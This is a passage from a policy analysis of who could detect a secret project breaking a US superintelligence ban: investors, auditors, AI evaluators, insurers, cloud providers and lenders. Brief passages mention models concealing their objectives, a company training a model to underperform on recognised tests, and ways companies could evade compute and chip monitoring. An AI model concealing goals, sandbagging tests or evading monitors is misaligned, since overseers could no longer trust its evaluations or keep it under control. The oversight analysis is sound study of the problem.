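Investors could also refuse to provide more money, but Anthropic already has a lot. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, which makes about $212 billion afterwards. Google can pay for research out of its advertising profits. Investors would have more influence in the long run, since Anthropic has promised to spend $750 billion or more on computing and will probably need to raise money again, but a secret project that took two years could be finished before then.

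Investors therefore do badly on all three of Kraakman's tests. They would rarely detect a secret project, they have little power to block one quickly, and many would profit from it. They would be more useful against an open violation, because lenders and pension funds tend to avoid companies that are obviously breaking criminal law.

### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed

Auditors see more than investors do, because a company has to show them its records. How much they miss is hard to measure, because nobody can count undetected frauds. Dyck and colleagues got around this problem by studying the frauds that came to light after the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed.

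Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms in the United States, audited about a fifth of large listed companies, including Enron. It collapsed after Enron's fraud came out in late 2001. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who were anxious not to miss another fraud like Enron's, and journalists and short sellers looked for scandals at the same companies. These companies received unusually close scrutiny because they had happened to choose Andersen.

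This works as an experiment if we assume that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. Let f be the share of companies committing fraud in each group, and d the normal chance that a fraud is detected. Investigators then find fraud at a share f of Andersen's former clients and d × f of other companies. Dividing the second share by the first gives d, which Dyck and colleagues wanted to estimate.

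The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. To exclude frauds that began after the scandal, it counted only misconduct that started before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. About 14 per cent of Andersen's former clients had broken accounting rules badly enough that they had to correct their accounts, against about 5 per cent of the others. The ratio of these two figures gives a detection rate of about a third. Other signs of misconduct gave somewhat different rates.

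| Sign of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud that auditors helped to expose | 21 | 29% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits by shareholders | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement actions over accounts | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues trust the first two rows most, because they cover the kinds of misconduct that a new auditor is likely to find. Combining them gives a detection rate of 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent.

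They found that in an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came out. If only a third of frauds come out, the true share is about 10 per cent, with a range of 7 to 14 per cent. They estimate that fraud destroys 1.6 per cent of the value of American listed companies each year, or $830 billion in 2021.

The first assumption holds up well. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on any of eight measures of fraud. From 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention had faded, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The second assumption, that the new auditors caught every fraud, is surely too strong. If even these nervous auditors missed some, the normal detection rate is below a third.

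There are other reasons for caution. A nervous auditor may demand corrections that an ordinary one would consider unnecessary, which would make ordinary auditors look worse than they are. Only about seven of the 21 frauds in the second row were at former Andersen clients. Almost all the lawsuits were settled, so in those cases no court decided whether anyone had meant to deceive. Using the 47 per cent in the lawsuit row lowers the estimate of how common securities fraud is from 10 per cent of companies to about 7.

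A one in three chance of detection would be a big improvement for a superintelligence ban. With a company worth $1.75 trillion at stake, the expected penalty would be about $583 billion, enough to deter a $500 billion project even if the company kept the gain. But the one in three figure covers discovery by any route, including employees and journalists, so it can't be added to the chance that an employee talks. It also applies to misconduct in the accounts, which auditors know how to examine. Dyck and colleagues think the extra scrutiny was less likely to expose hidden offences such as price-fixing, because looking for them isn't an auditor's job, and a secret AI project would be a hidden offence too.

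### Auditors who depend on the company they audit

Andersen failed Kraakman's third test as well as the first. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting, and the partners in charge of the account had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron. Andersen as a whole had much more to lose, and later lost it, but the partners didn't act as though they expected that.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this conflict of interest matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, selected at random. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them a fixed fee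 from a central fund. Other engineers made unannounced visits to repeat some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors could earn more by being accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

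This is strong evidence, because Duflo and colleagues assigned plants to the new system at random. It doesn't establish which changes mattered most, since they introduced several together. The method also relied on somebody being able to put a probe in the same chimney and get a comparable reading. An AI regulator could repeat an auditor's tests, but only on models the auditor had been allowed to see.

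### What a financial auditor would see at an AI company

A financial auditor can examine a developer's payroll, chip purchases, and bills for electricity and cloud computing. From those records, the auditor can learn how much the research costs but very little about its purpose. SAN reports that Anthropic spends almost all its revenue on research and development, so one more research project would hardly stand out.

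Auditors also concentrate on amounts large enough to matter to investors. For companies without steady profits, a common rule of thumb sets that threshold at about 1 per cent of revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. That is about $67 billion a year, which would put the threshold at roughly $670 million. If an Nvidia B200 chip costs $4 an hour to use, a thousand of them could reach the 10^25 operations in the Sanders and Casar pause in about two months, for about $6 million. A run a hundred times larger would cost about $600 million, which is still below the threshold.

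An auditor who did learn of a forbidden project couldn't dismiss it as too small, because the cost of getting caught would matter a great deal to investors. American law requires auditors who find a probable crime to tell the company's management and make sure the board's audit committee knows. If the crime has a material effect on the accounts and the company does nothing, the auditor must report formally to the board, and the SEC must hear about it within days. The auditor could also refuse to approve the accounts, which would endanger the company's stock market listing.

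So auditors have the power to block a violation, but only if they happen to find it. Their rules require them to look for crimes that directly change the figures in the accounts, such as tax evasion, and much less for other crimes. In 2023 the American audit regulator proposed making them search more widely for violations of the law, but the proposal stalled after accounting firms and companies objected that auditors aren't lawyers. Auditors also lack expertise in machine learning, which they might need to recognize a violation of the ban.

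The threat of lawsuits could do more to keep auditors alert. Under a doctrine called *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault"), courts often won't let a company that took part in a fraud sue its auditor for missing the fraud. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Shapira (2024) urges judges to rethink that doctrine and to let shareholders inspect documents about the work of gatekeepers such as auditors. Shareholders of an AI company could then find out what its auditors had asked and what they had chosen to ignore.

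### Specialist AI auditors

People who test AI models for a living would understand far more of what they saw. So far they have mostly examined models that a developer was about to release. When METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions about how it had trained the model, but METR largely had to take those answers on trust.

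Anthropic has begun to admit evaluators, and Amodei promised them much the same access as employees. They could read internal messages, ask researchers what a training run was for, and notice when somebody avoided the question. That would make them much better than a financial auditor at detecting a banned project, though they could still miss one known only to a small team.

Models are becoming harder to test. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they behave may decline. A dishonest company could also train a model to do badly whenever it recognised a test. An evaluator would then certify that the model fell short of human performance in "most domains" when it didn't.

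The most promising check may combine financial and technical auditors. A financial auditor can establish how many chips a company owns or rents, and a technical auditor can ask what each chip did. If a company has 100,000 chips and its project records account for 99,000, the other 1,000 need explaining. The technical auditor could also inspect the code and results of randomly chosen jobs from those records, much as a financial auditor samples invoices. The company could still mislabel a job, but its false records would have to withstand a specialist's questions. It could also hide banned research inside a permitted project, which counting chips would not reveal.

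### Independent verification organisations

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make such auditors compulsory. It would create "independent verification organizations", which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one.

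Under the draft, each developer would write its own plan for limiting catastrophic risks, and the auditor would check whether the plan was adequate and whether the company followed it. The plan would have to cover how the company uses models internally as well as what it releases. Auditors would get "sufficient access" to company materials and send their reports to the Center. The draft doesn't ban superintelligence, but if Congress also passed a ban, it could tell the same auditors to check for forbidden work.

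Whether these auditors would notice a violation would depend largely on what "sufficient" means. If it included computing records and unreleased models, they would have a better chance than anyone else outside the company. But the company could hide evidence from them if it were allowed to decide what was relevant.

Auditors would have only modest power to block a violation. The summary mentions no right for them to stop a training run or a release. They could refer violations to the US attorney general, or to state attorneys general who had asked for referrals, and the attorneys general could ask a court to intervene. Fines go up to $1 million a day, so a year at the maximum would come to $365 million, about 0.02 per cent of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading. A referral under a criminal ban would frighten companies much more, because it could start an investigation with search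 warrants.

The auditors' incentives look like the weakest part of the scheme. Each developer would hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did, and there are few developers to work for. If there were five, an auditor that lost one as a client would lose a fifth of its market. Auditors would also be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. This immunity may be needed to get anyone to take the job, since a single mistake could otherwise bankrupt them, but it removes one reason to be careful. The remaining incentive is that the Center could revoke an auditor's licence for a serious lack of independence or for outdated methods.

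Congress could copy most of the remedy used in Gujarat. The draft already lets the Center collect fees from large developers, and the Center could use that money to pay auditors, whom it would assign to companies itself. With so few companies, random assignment would help less than it did among Gujarat's hundreds of plants, because an auditor could expect to meet the same client again. The Center could partly make up for this by sending a second team, without warning, to repeat part of an audit, and by paying a bonus for findings that the second team confirmed. Surprise would also matter for the audits themselves, because a company that knows the date of its next inspection can prepare for it. Dyck and colleagues point out that Andersen's clients had no chance to prepare for their new auditors.

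## Insurers and cloud providers: could a supplier refuse?

An auditor who finds a violation can report it, but the researchers may carry on until a court acts. Some of the company's suppliers could act sooner. An insurer could cancel the company's cover, and a cloud provider could switch off the machines. But either would have to know about the project and be willing to lose a customer over it.

### How insurers influence their customers

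An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it has a reason to make them careful. It can charge risky customers more, inspect them, require precautions, make them pay the first part of every loss, or refuse to cover them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects examples of insurers doing this well. Insurers inspect American nuclear power stations and adjust each station's premium for its engineering. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and later lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

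Suppose an insurer agrees to pay $20 billion if an AI company causes a catastrophe. If the insurer puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 each year, it has to charge at least $20 million a year to break even. If an inspection reveals poor safeguards and it raises its estimate to 1 in 200, the premium rises to $100 million. The company can then save $80 million a year by fixing the safeguards, even if it doesn't care about the people they protect.

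But insurance also makes customers less careful, because somebody else will pay for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout's model combines the two effects:

care with insurance = care without insurance − moral hazard + the insurer's influence

Insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's influence is larger than the moral hazard. For example, a company might spend $100 million a year on safety without insurance, when $300 million would be best for society. Once insured, it is tempted to cut this to $80 million, but the insurer won't renew the policy unless it spends $150 million. That is $50 million more than it would spend without insurance, but still only half of what would be best. If the insurer never checks, the company spends $80 million, which is $20 million less than it would have spent without insurance.

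### When insurance works, according to Trout

An insurer can improve on a company's decisions only if it has better incentives than the company. Trout thinks insurers often have better incentives to avoid catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. Customers will punish a company for selling them a bad product, but they have less reason to punish it for endangering strangers. Managers who expect to move on in a few years may neglect a disaster that is unlikely to happen before they leave. Insurers have to take rare disasters more seriously. European rules require them to hold enough capital to have a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving the next year, so they should fail only about once every 200 years.

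Several things determine whether the insurer then makes an effort. Large business customers are worth inspecting individually, while households usually aren't. An insurer that could lose billions on one claim can't wait for years of accident statistics before it studies the risk. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, especially mutuals, which belong to their policyholders. If a company can escape liability with a clever defence, its insurer may find it cheaper to pay for lawyers than for safety, and so can end up helping the company comply only on paper. Trout cites research in which insurers mainly coached employers to avoid discrimination lawsuits, and other work in which they hired lawyers who helped companies bury damaging information after cyberattacks.

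Trout identifies several problems at frontier developers that an insurer could correct. They are racing for market share and underfund safety research that their rivals could copy. An accident at one of them could ruin the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but no single company would bear the full cost. The founders also tend to be overconfident. The company willing to build the most powerful system fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, and the same would be true of a company that broke a ban.

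Trout doesn't expect the market to fix this on its own, because overconfident companies buy too little insurance. Trout proposes legally requiring the few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialist mutual insurer. Companies couldn't meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that a company sets up to cover only itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in AI insurance, though the company didn't fund the research.

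A mutual insurer owned by rival AI developers could be useful under a superintelligence ban because its members would have both the expertise and the motive to inspect each other. They know how to train a model, and they would have to help pay if one of them caused a disaster. A clean inspection would also give each developer some reassurance that the others had stopped. However, members would worry about showing their methods to competitors, and a mutual with only five members might agree to keep inspections lax.

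### What AI insurance covers

When Trout surveyed insurance for AI companies in 2025, very few policies mentioned AI, and most cover came unintentionally from older wording. A policy for professional mistakes, for example, might pay if an AI agent put a bug into a customer's code, and a general liability policy might pay if AI built into a machine injured somebody. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour, so brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from chatbots' false statements or copyright breaches.

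Insurers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" losses of the 2010s, when they discovered that old property policies covered hacking. They were starting to exclude AI from their policies. Trout cites a law firm's May 2025 account that these exclusions were spreading, and plans by Verisk, which supplies insurers with standard wording, to introduce new exclusions for generative AI. Policies that explicitly covered AI were only beginning to appear.

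Catastrophes were largely uninsured already. Policies exclude nuclear and radiological harm, warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for a single error, so if the limit is $5 million and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays $5 million in total. Because insurers would lose so little in a catastrophe, they have little reason to study the research that could cause one.

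### Why a ban gives insurers little reason to inspect

Trout's model is about accidents, whereas a company that breaks a ban chooses to. Insurers can price fire cover because customers don't want fires. If they covered deliberate crimes, a customer could buy a policy and then decide to commit one, which is an extreme form of moral hazard. Insurers therefore normally exclude deliberate crimes, so a ban would remove any cover a superintelligence project had.

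Excluding forbidden AI projects from coverage may put pressure on the company, but it also removes the insurer's reason to look for them. A fire insurer inspects a factory because it will have to pay if the factory burns down. An insurer that owes nothing for a forbidden project would probably learn of it only when the company made a claim, after the damage was done.

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance is a partial exception, because the insurer might have to pay if directors settled a lawsuit over a forbidden project. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a client is running such a project, and a 27 per cent chance that an existing project would be discovered within three years. If it would then pay $237.5 million, as Boeing's insurers did, its expected loss is about $3.2 million. A team of specialist inspectors could easily cost more than that over three years,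 while adding a superintelligence exclusion to the policy would cost almost nothing.

Directors and officers (D&O) insurers rarely monitor companies even for ordinary corporate misconduct. According to Trout's summary of Tom Baker and Sean Griffith's *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006), these insurers often fail to take steps that could meaningfully limit misconduct. An AI company's insurer would be trying to detect violations of a superintelligence ban, which are much harder to understand than false accounts.

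Congress could give insurers a reason to inspect by making them pay victims even when a company had broken the ban on purpose. The insurer could then sue the company to get its money back. Insurers would probably demand access to computing records as a condition of cover, so that they could discover a forbidden project before they had to pay for the harm it caused. But they might refuse to sell any policy on those terms, in which case a rule requiring insurance would also shut down AI companies that obeyed the ban.

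### Do the richest developers need insurance?

An insurer's refusal matters only if the company needs the policy. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage on the commercial market by combining several large policies, and asks which developers could pay that much themselves.

| Developer | Finances in 2025 | Could it pay $20 billion itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta | Assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars each | Yes |
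| xAI | Valued at $80 billion, with the backing of Elon Musk, who had about $374 billion | Probably |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion, with revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 | Perhaps, if investors supplied more money |
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion, with revenue running at about $2 billion a year | Doubtful |
| Mistral | Valued at about $6 billion, with revenue of about $30 million a year | No |

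By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had about $212 billion on hand after its share sale, so it could now pay $20 billion out of its cash. Trout puts the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion, which is less than Anthropic's value on its first day of trading.

Premiums are also too small to influence such a company much. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $67 billion a year, so it takes in the $80 million from the earlier example in about ten hours. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash in case of a major accident. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, and Trout had previously argued that developers' inability to pay for a disaster was the main problem.

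If a company openly defied a ban, insurers could still hurt it by cancelling its general liability and cyber policies. According to Trout, companies practically need these policies to sell to large businesses. Without them, the company might lose many of its customers. But insurers wouldn't cancel policies over a secret project, because they wouldn't know about it.

### What a cloud provider can see

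A cloud provider knows more than an insurer because the work happens on its machines. It bills customers for chips and hours, so it can calculate the largest training run a customer could have done. If a customer rents a thousand Nvidia B200s for two months, the provider knows, without reading the customer's code, that the customer could have reached the limit in the Sanders and Casar pause.

Finding out what the chips did is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, examines how governments could check this without exposing a company's secrets. The paper is about agreements between rival countries, but a cloud provider could help with several of its methods because it controls the building where the chips are kept.

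Inspectors could use power meters to compare the electricity the chips used with an estimate of what the declared work should take. A large gap would suggest that some work was undeclared. Inspectors could also repeat parts of a declared training run on a separate, trusted computer to see whether they got the same result. A device on the cables between chips could copy the data passing through, so that a secure computer could check whether it fits the work the customer described. Security features inside the chips could also record what the chips had done.

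Some security features are already common in AI chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that companies could get around checks based on chips, cables and meters until much more research is done. They think interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner. Data-centre technicians would be useful in those programmes because their careers and savings don't usually depend on the customer's success. They might notice that a customer had asked for an isolated group of machines, but few would know why the customer wanted it.

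Even perfect monitoring of the chips wouldn't show whether a model beat humans in "most domains". Baker and colleagues argue more generally that proving a company obeyed a technical rule doesn't prove that the rule prevents the danger.

### The American rule on remote access

The US government has recently made suppliers police their customers for a different reason. It restricts sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but they had been renting the same chips in other countries' data centres. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security clarified in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a seller needs a licence to supply any firm with a Chinese parent, wherever the firm is. The bureau dealt with renting in a rule that took effect on 19 November.

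The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies that are based in China or certain other countries, or owned by companies based there. The bureau decides each application individually. The rule covers ordinary AI chips, and repeatedly uses the term "Super Intelligence" only because a presidential order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with it.

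A rule that depended only on what suppliers knew would reward those who asked no questions. So the bureau also requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly. In January it had issued a similar but narrower rule in the Federal Register, which allowed certain chip exports to China only if the buyer ran rigorous "know your customer" checks meant to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

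Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how the rule closes some loopholes. The limit applies to the total across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several connected sites. It also applies to chips already installed, so a data centre that bought its chips for another customer needs a licence to start serving a Chinese company with them. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

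The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. That is roughly 350 B200s. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) concludes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that a limit this low covers almost any AI data centre. At half their rated speed, 350 B200s would take five or six months to perform 10^25 operations, so a similar limit would suit the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill fairly well.

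### Lenders started checking too

By early December the rule was too new to show whether data centres would obey it, but lenders reacted almost at once. Banks worried that a borrower without a licence would end up with an empty building and no income to repay its loan. The day before the rule took effect, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reported that Citi and JPMorgan had added terms about chip exports to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital.

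By the following month, lenders were checking data centres' customer lists and requiring proof of an export licence before releasing money for chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny* (2026). Bridge's $6.6 billion loan was delayed. At least one bank turned down a $372 million loan to Digital Halo, whose Malaysian site serves Alibaba, and a private fund backed away from lending GMI Cloud $300 million for chips that Tencent was expected to use. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, counted four affected loans worth $7.8 billion, though reportedly no deal had been cancelled by late November.

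Lenders may go further and require data centres to make their customers disclose who really uses the computing power and report any change of ownership, the lawyer Manoj Purush predicts in a Taiwanese news report, *美晶片禁令衝擊亞洲數據中心 花旗與大華銀行嚴審放貸* (方, 2026). Nobody had to order the banks to check borrowers more closely. Their own money was at risk because some borrowers might not get licences, a possibility described in AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026).

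This is better evidence for suppliers as enforcers than anything from the insurance market, but the banks were asking simple questions. A bank can check whether a borrower holds a licence and whether its biggest tenant has a Chinese parent. If Congress banned superintelligence, a bank could ask whether a developer had a valid charter from the new department, but a developer with a secret project would have one too.

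### Could the same duties enforce a ban?

Checking who a customer is, as the remote access rule requires, would not show whether that customer was breaking a ban on superintelligence. Anthropic or OpenAI would pass any check designed to find Chinese owners. The rule even exempts companies with American headquarters from the licences it now requires for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as long as the exporter files certain reports.

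Congress could still reuse much of the machinery. It could bar chip makers from supplying large data centres whose operators had no licence, and bar licensed operators from renting out more than a certain amount of computing without seeing the customer's charter. Operators would report each customer's use to the department every month, and the customer would separately report what it had used the chips for. If the two totals didn't match, the department would send an inspector. The operator's report would make computing harder to hide, much as employers' reports to the tax authorities make wages hard to hide.

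The reports would have to name each customer's ultimate owner. Otherwise a developer could escape notice by renting 200 B200s from each of three providers, using a different subsidiary each time. Each rental would be below the 350-chip limit, but the 600 chips together could perform 10^25 operations in a little over three months. If the reports named the owner, the department could add up the chips across all three providers, which no single provider could do.

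A developer might describe forbidden work as something legal, and its provider would have no easy way to tell. So the reports would be most useful for enforcing the pause, which has a numerical limit. For the permanent ban, they would mainly help the department decide where to inspect.

### Developers with their own machines

The biggest weakness of using cloud providers to enforce a ban is that some developers don't need them. Garcia Herrero reports that, as of June 2026, companies had built 48 per cent of live American data-centre capacity for themselves. Google has its own data centres, so it would have to refuse its own lab, Google DeepMind. Outsiders also can't easily tell who supplies xAI. In 2025, Trout could not establish whether the company owned or rented the 200,000 Nvidia chips in its Colossus supercomputer.

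A developer with its own data centers still needs a chip supplier, and one that designs its own chips usually needs another company's factory to make them. The remote access rule already places duties on those factories. But a large developer that was refused new chips would still have its old ones, and it would need only a small fraction of them for a forbidden project.

Suppliers may also have too much to lose by refusing. Anthropic has promised to spend $750 billion or more on computing, and a provider that cut it off on suspicion of breaking the ban would risk losing its share of that money. Some providers are large shareholders in the developers they serve, which makes their conflict of interest much worse.

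Suppose a developer rents computing for a 10^27-operation training run for about $600 million and expects to gain $500 billion from the result. A provider with no stake in the developer earns at most the $600 million. If helping with a crime could cost the provider $60 billion, even a 1 per cent chance of being caught would cancel out that revenue. Now suppose the provider also owns 10 per cent of the developer, and the developer is worth $1.75 trillion. Even with a 10 per cent chance that discovery destroys both the developer and its gain, keeping quiet would raise the value of the provider's shares by $27.5 billion on average. At the same chance of discovery, the $60 billion penalty would reduce that by only $6 billion on average.

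Congress could respond by greatly increasing penalties for providers or by giving the job to companies without a stake. The second would be difficult because the industry is so closely connected. Microsoft, for example, rents out computing power and is also one of the few customers Anthropic says it depends on.

Chip makers also have financial ties to their customers. 方 reports that Nvidia has been giving guarantees and promising to rent computing power so that some AI developers and cloud companies can borrow money for its chips. If Nvidia had guaranteed a developer's loan, it could have to repay that loan after cutting the developer off. A supplier's controls can also fail. According to a news summary published beside 方's article, Nvidia disclosed serious weaknesses in its financial controls on 4 December and was reviewing some of its Taiwanese shipments of restricted products. A review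 doesn't mean that Nvidia broke any rules, but relying on one company's records as the main defence against superintelligence would be risky.

### Research that needs only a few chips

Neither insurers nor cloud providers could do much about early research into better training methods. A single server with eight B200s, running for a week, performs about 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the pause's limit. At $4 an hour for each chip, that costs about $5,400. A researcher could run a hundred such experiments in about two years for roughly $540,000. A company could hide that much work among its ordinary projects or do it on a server it already owned.

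Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude research on this scale. Their methods are for work that uses thousands of chips for months, partly to keep inspectors from interfering with everybody else. This limit is sensible for most purposes, since a government that monitored every eight-chip server would be monitoring universities, hospitals and many small businesses.

A company would usually still need a lot of computing to turn a discovery into a powerful model, and its supplier might notice then. But each discovery reduces the computing needed. If better methods halved it every nine months, 350 chips could do three years from now what takes 5,600 today. To catch the same projects then, the government would have to lower its limit from 350 chips to about 22, or three servers.

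## How AI companies have behaved under weakly enforced rules

Under a superintelligence ban, a company would mostly decide for itself whether to stop research that ran on a few servers. No developer has faced such a ban yet, but the largest have been bound for several years by promises and laws, with hardly anyone checking whether they complied. Their behavior is the most direct evidence available of how they might treat a ban.

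### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the Biden White House. The promises included testing their models for dangers, reporting what the models could do, and protecting the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The White House set no penalty for breaking a promise and gave nobody the job of checking.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no tests and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company passed 53 per cent of the tests. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple, which had made its commitments a year after the first group, came last with 13.

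A company that did the promised work but published nothing about it scored zero, so a failed test doesn't prove a broken promise. Other scores may be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a relevant step even if the company also did things that contradicted it, and many companies passed the tests on watermarking audio and images only because they didn't generate either. The promises were also so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements.

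The differences in scores between promises are more informative than the overall average. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. On protecting model weights, the companies averaged about 17 per cent, and 11 scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security without disclosing it. But secrecy can't explain why eight companies scored zero on offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws, because such rewards work only if people know about them.

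The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. This gives some support to the idea that the biggest developers comply better, though they also have more staff to write the documents.

In July 2023 OpenAI made a much more expensive promise of its own, to give 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. Nobody outside the company could see how it divided up its chips. In May 2024 about half a dozen people familiar with the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never got close to 20 per cent. Jan Leike, who had jointly led the team, resigned that month and said publicly that it had struggled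 to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and faced no penalty.

### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. Each company was supposed to define in its framework what level of risk would be intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. A company that couldn't do this would not develop or release the model.

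Anyone could check online whether a company had published a framework, and METR counted 12 that had done so in 2025. xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which applied to unspecified future models. It promised a final version within three months and took six. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety document and published one about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, while Google said it had kept its public commitments. Both companies got some bad press but faced no other penalty.

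AI companies find it harder to follow a safety framework than to publish one, and the promise to stop is the hardest part to keep. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their promises to pause if their models approached certain dangers. The institute campaigns for a ban and may judge the companies harshly, but Anthropic dropped its promise publicly.

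The four companies weakened their promises to pause as their models became more capable. They had written those promises themselves, so they could change them instead of breaking them. They couldn't loosen a superintelligence ban on their own, because Congress would write it, but the promises were the closest thing they had to a ban.

A better example came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and extra safeguards to keep it from helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic's framework required these measures once the company could no longer rule out that a model was dangerous enough to need them. They cost money and sometimes blocked legitimate users. About a week earlier, though, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders.

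### California's SB 53

California turned some of these promises into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law follows a "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had recommended to the governor in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, because they know most about the technology, and the state then checks what they disclose. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and others for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

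The law firms O’Melveny and McGuireWoods (2025) describe most of the duties of a large developer. Some are much easier to check than others.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Anyone |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Anyone, except for parts the company has redacted |
| Follow its own framework | Mostly its own staff |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally | The state, if it knows what a summary left out |
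| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Its own staff, and sometimes a victim |

The summaries of internal risks are the most relevant to a superintelligence ban, because they cover models that the public hasn't seen. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) notes that the state must keep the summaries confidential. Cal OES, the emergency agency that receives them, says on its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* that a developer can send them every three months or propose another reasonable schedule. SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, but it doesn't require outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill that required them.

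Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Legislators had cut that maximum from $10 million. Anthropic currently takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

Even so, the companies have done at least some of what the law requires. Anthropic, which had supported the bill, published a framework for complying with it in December 2025, before it took effect. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework. The fine is too small to explain why they complied, but publishing a framework takes little effort.

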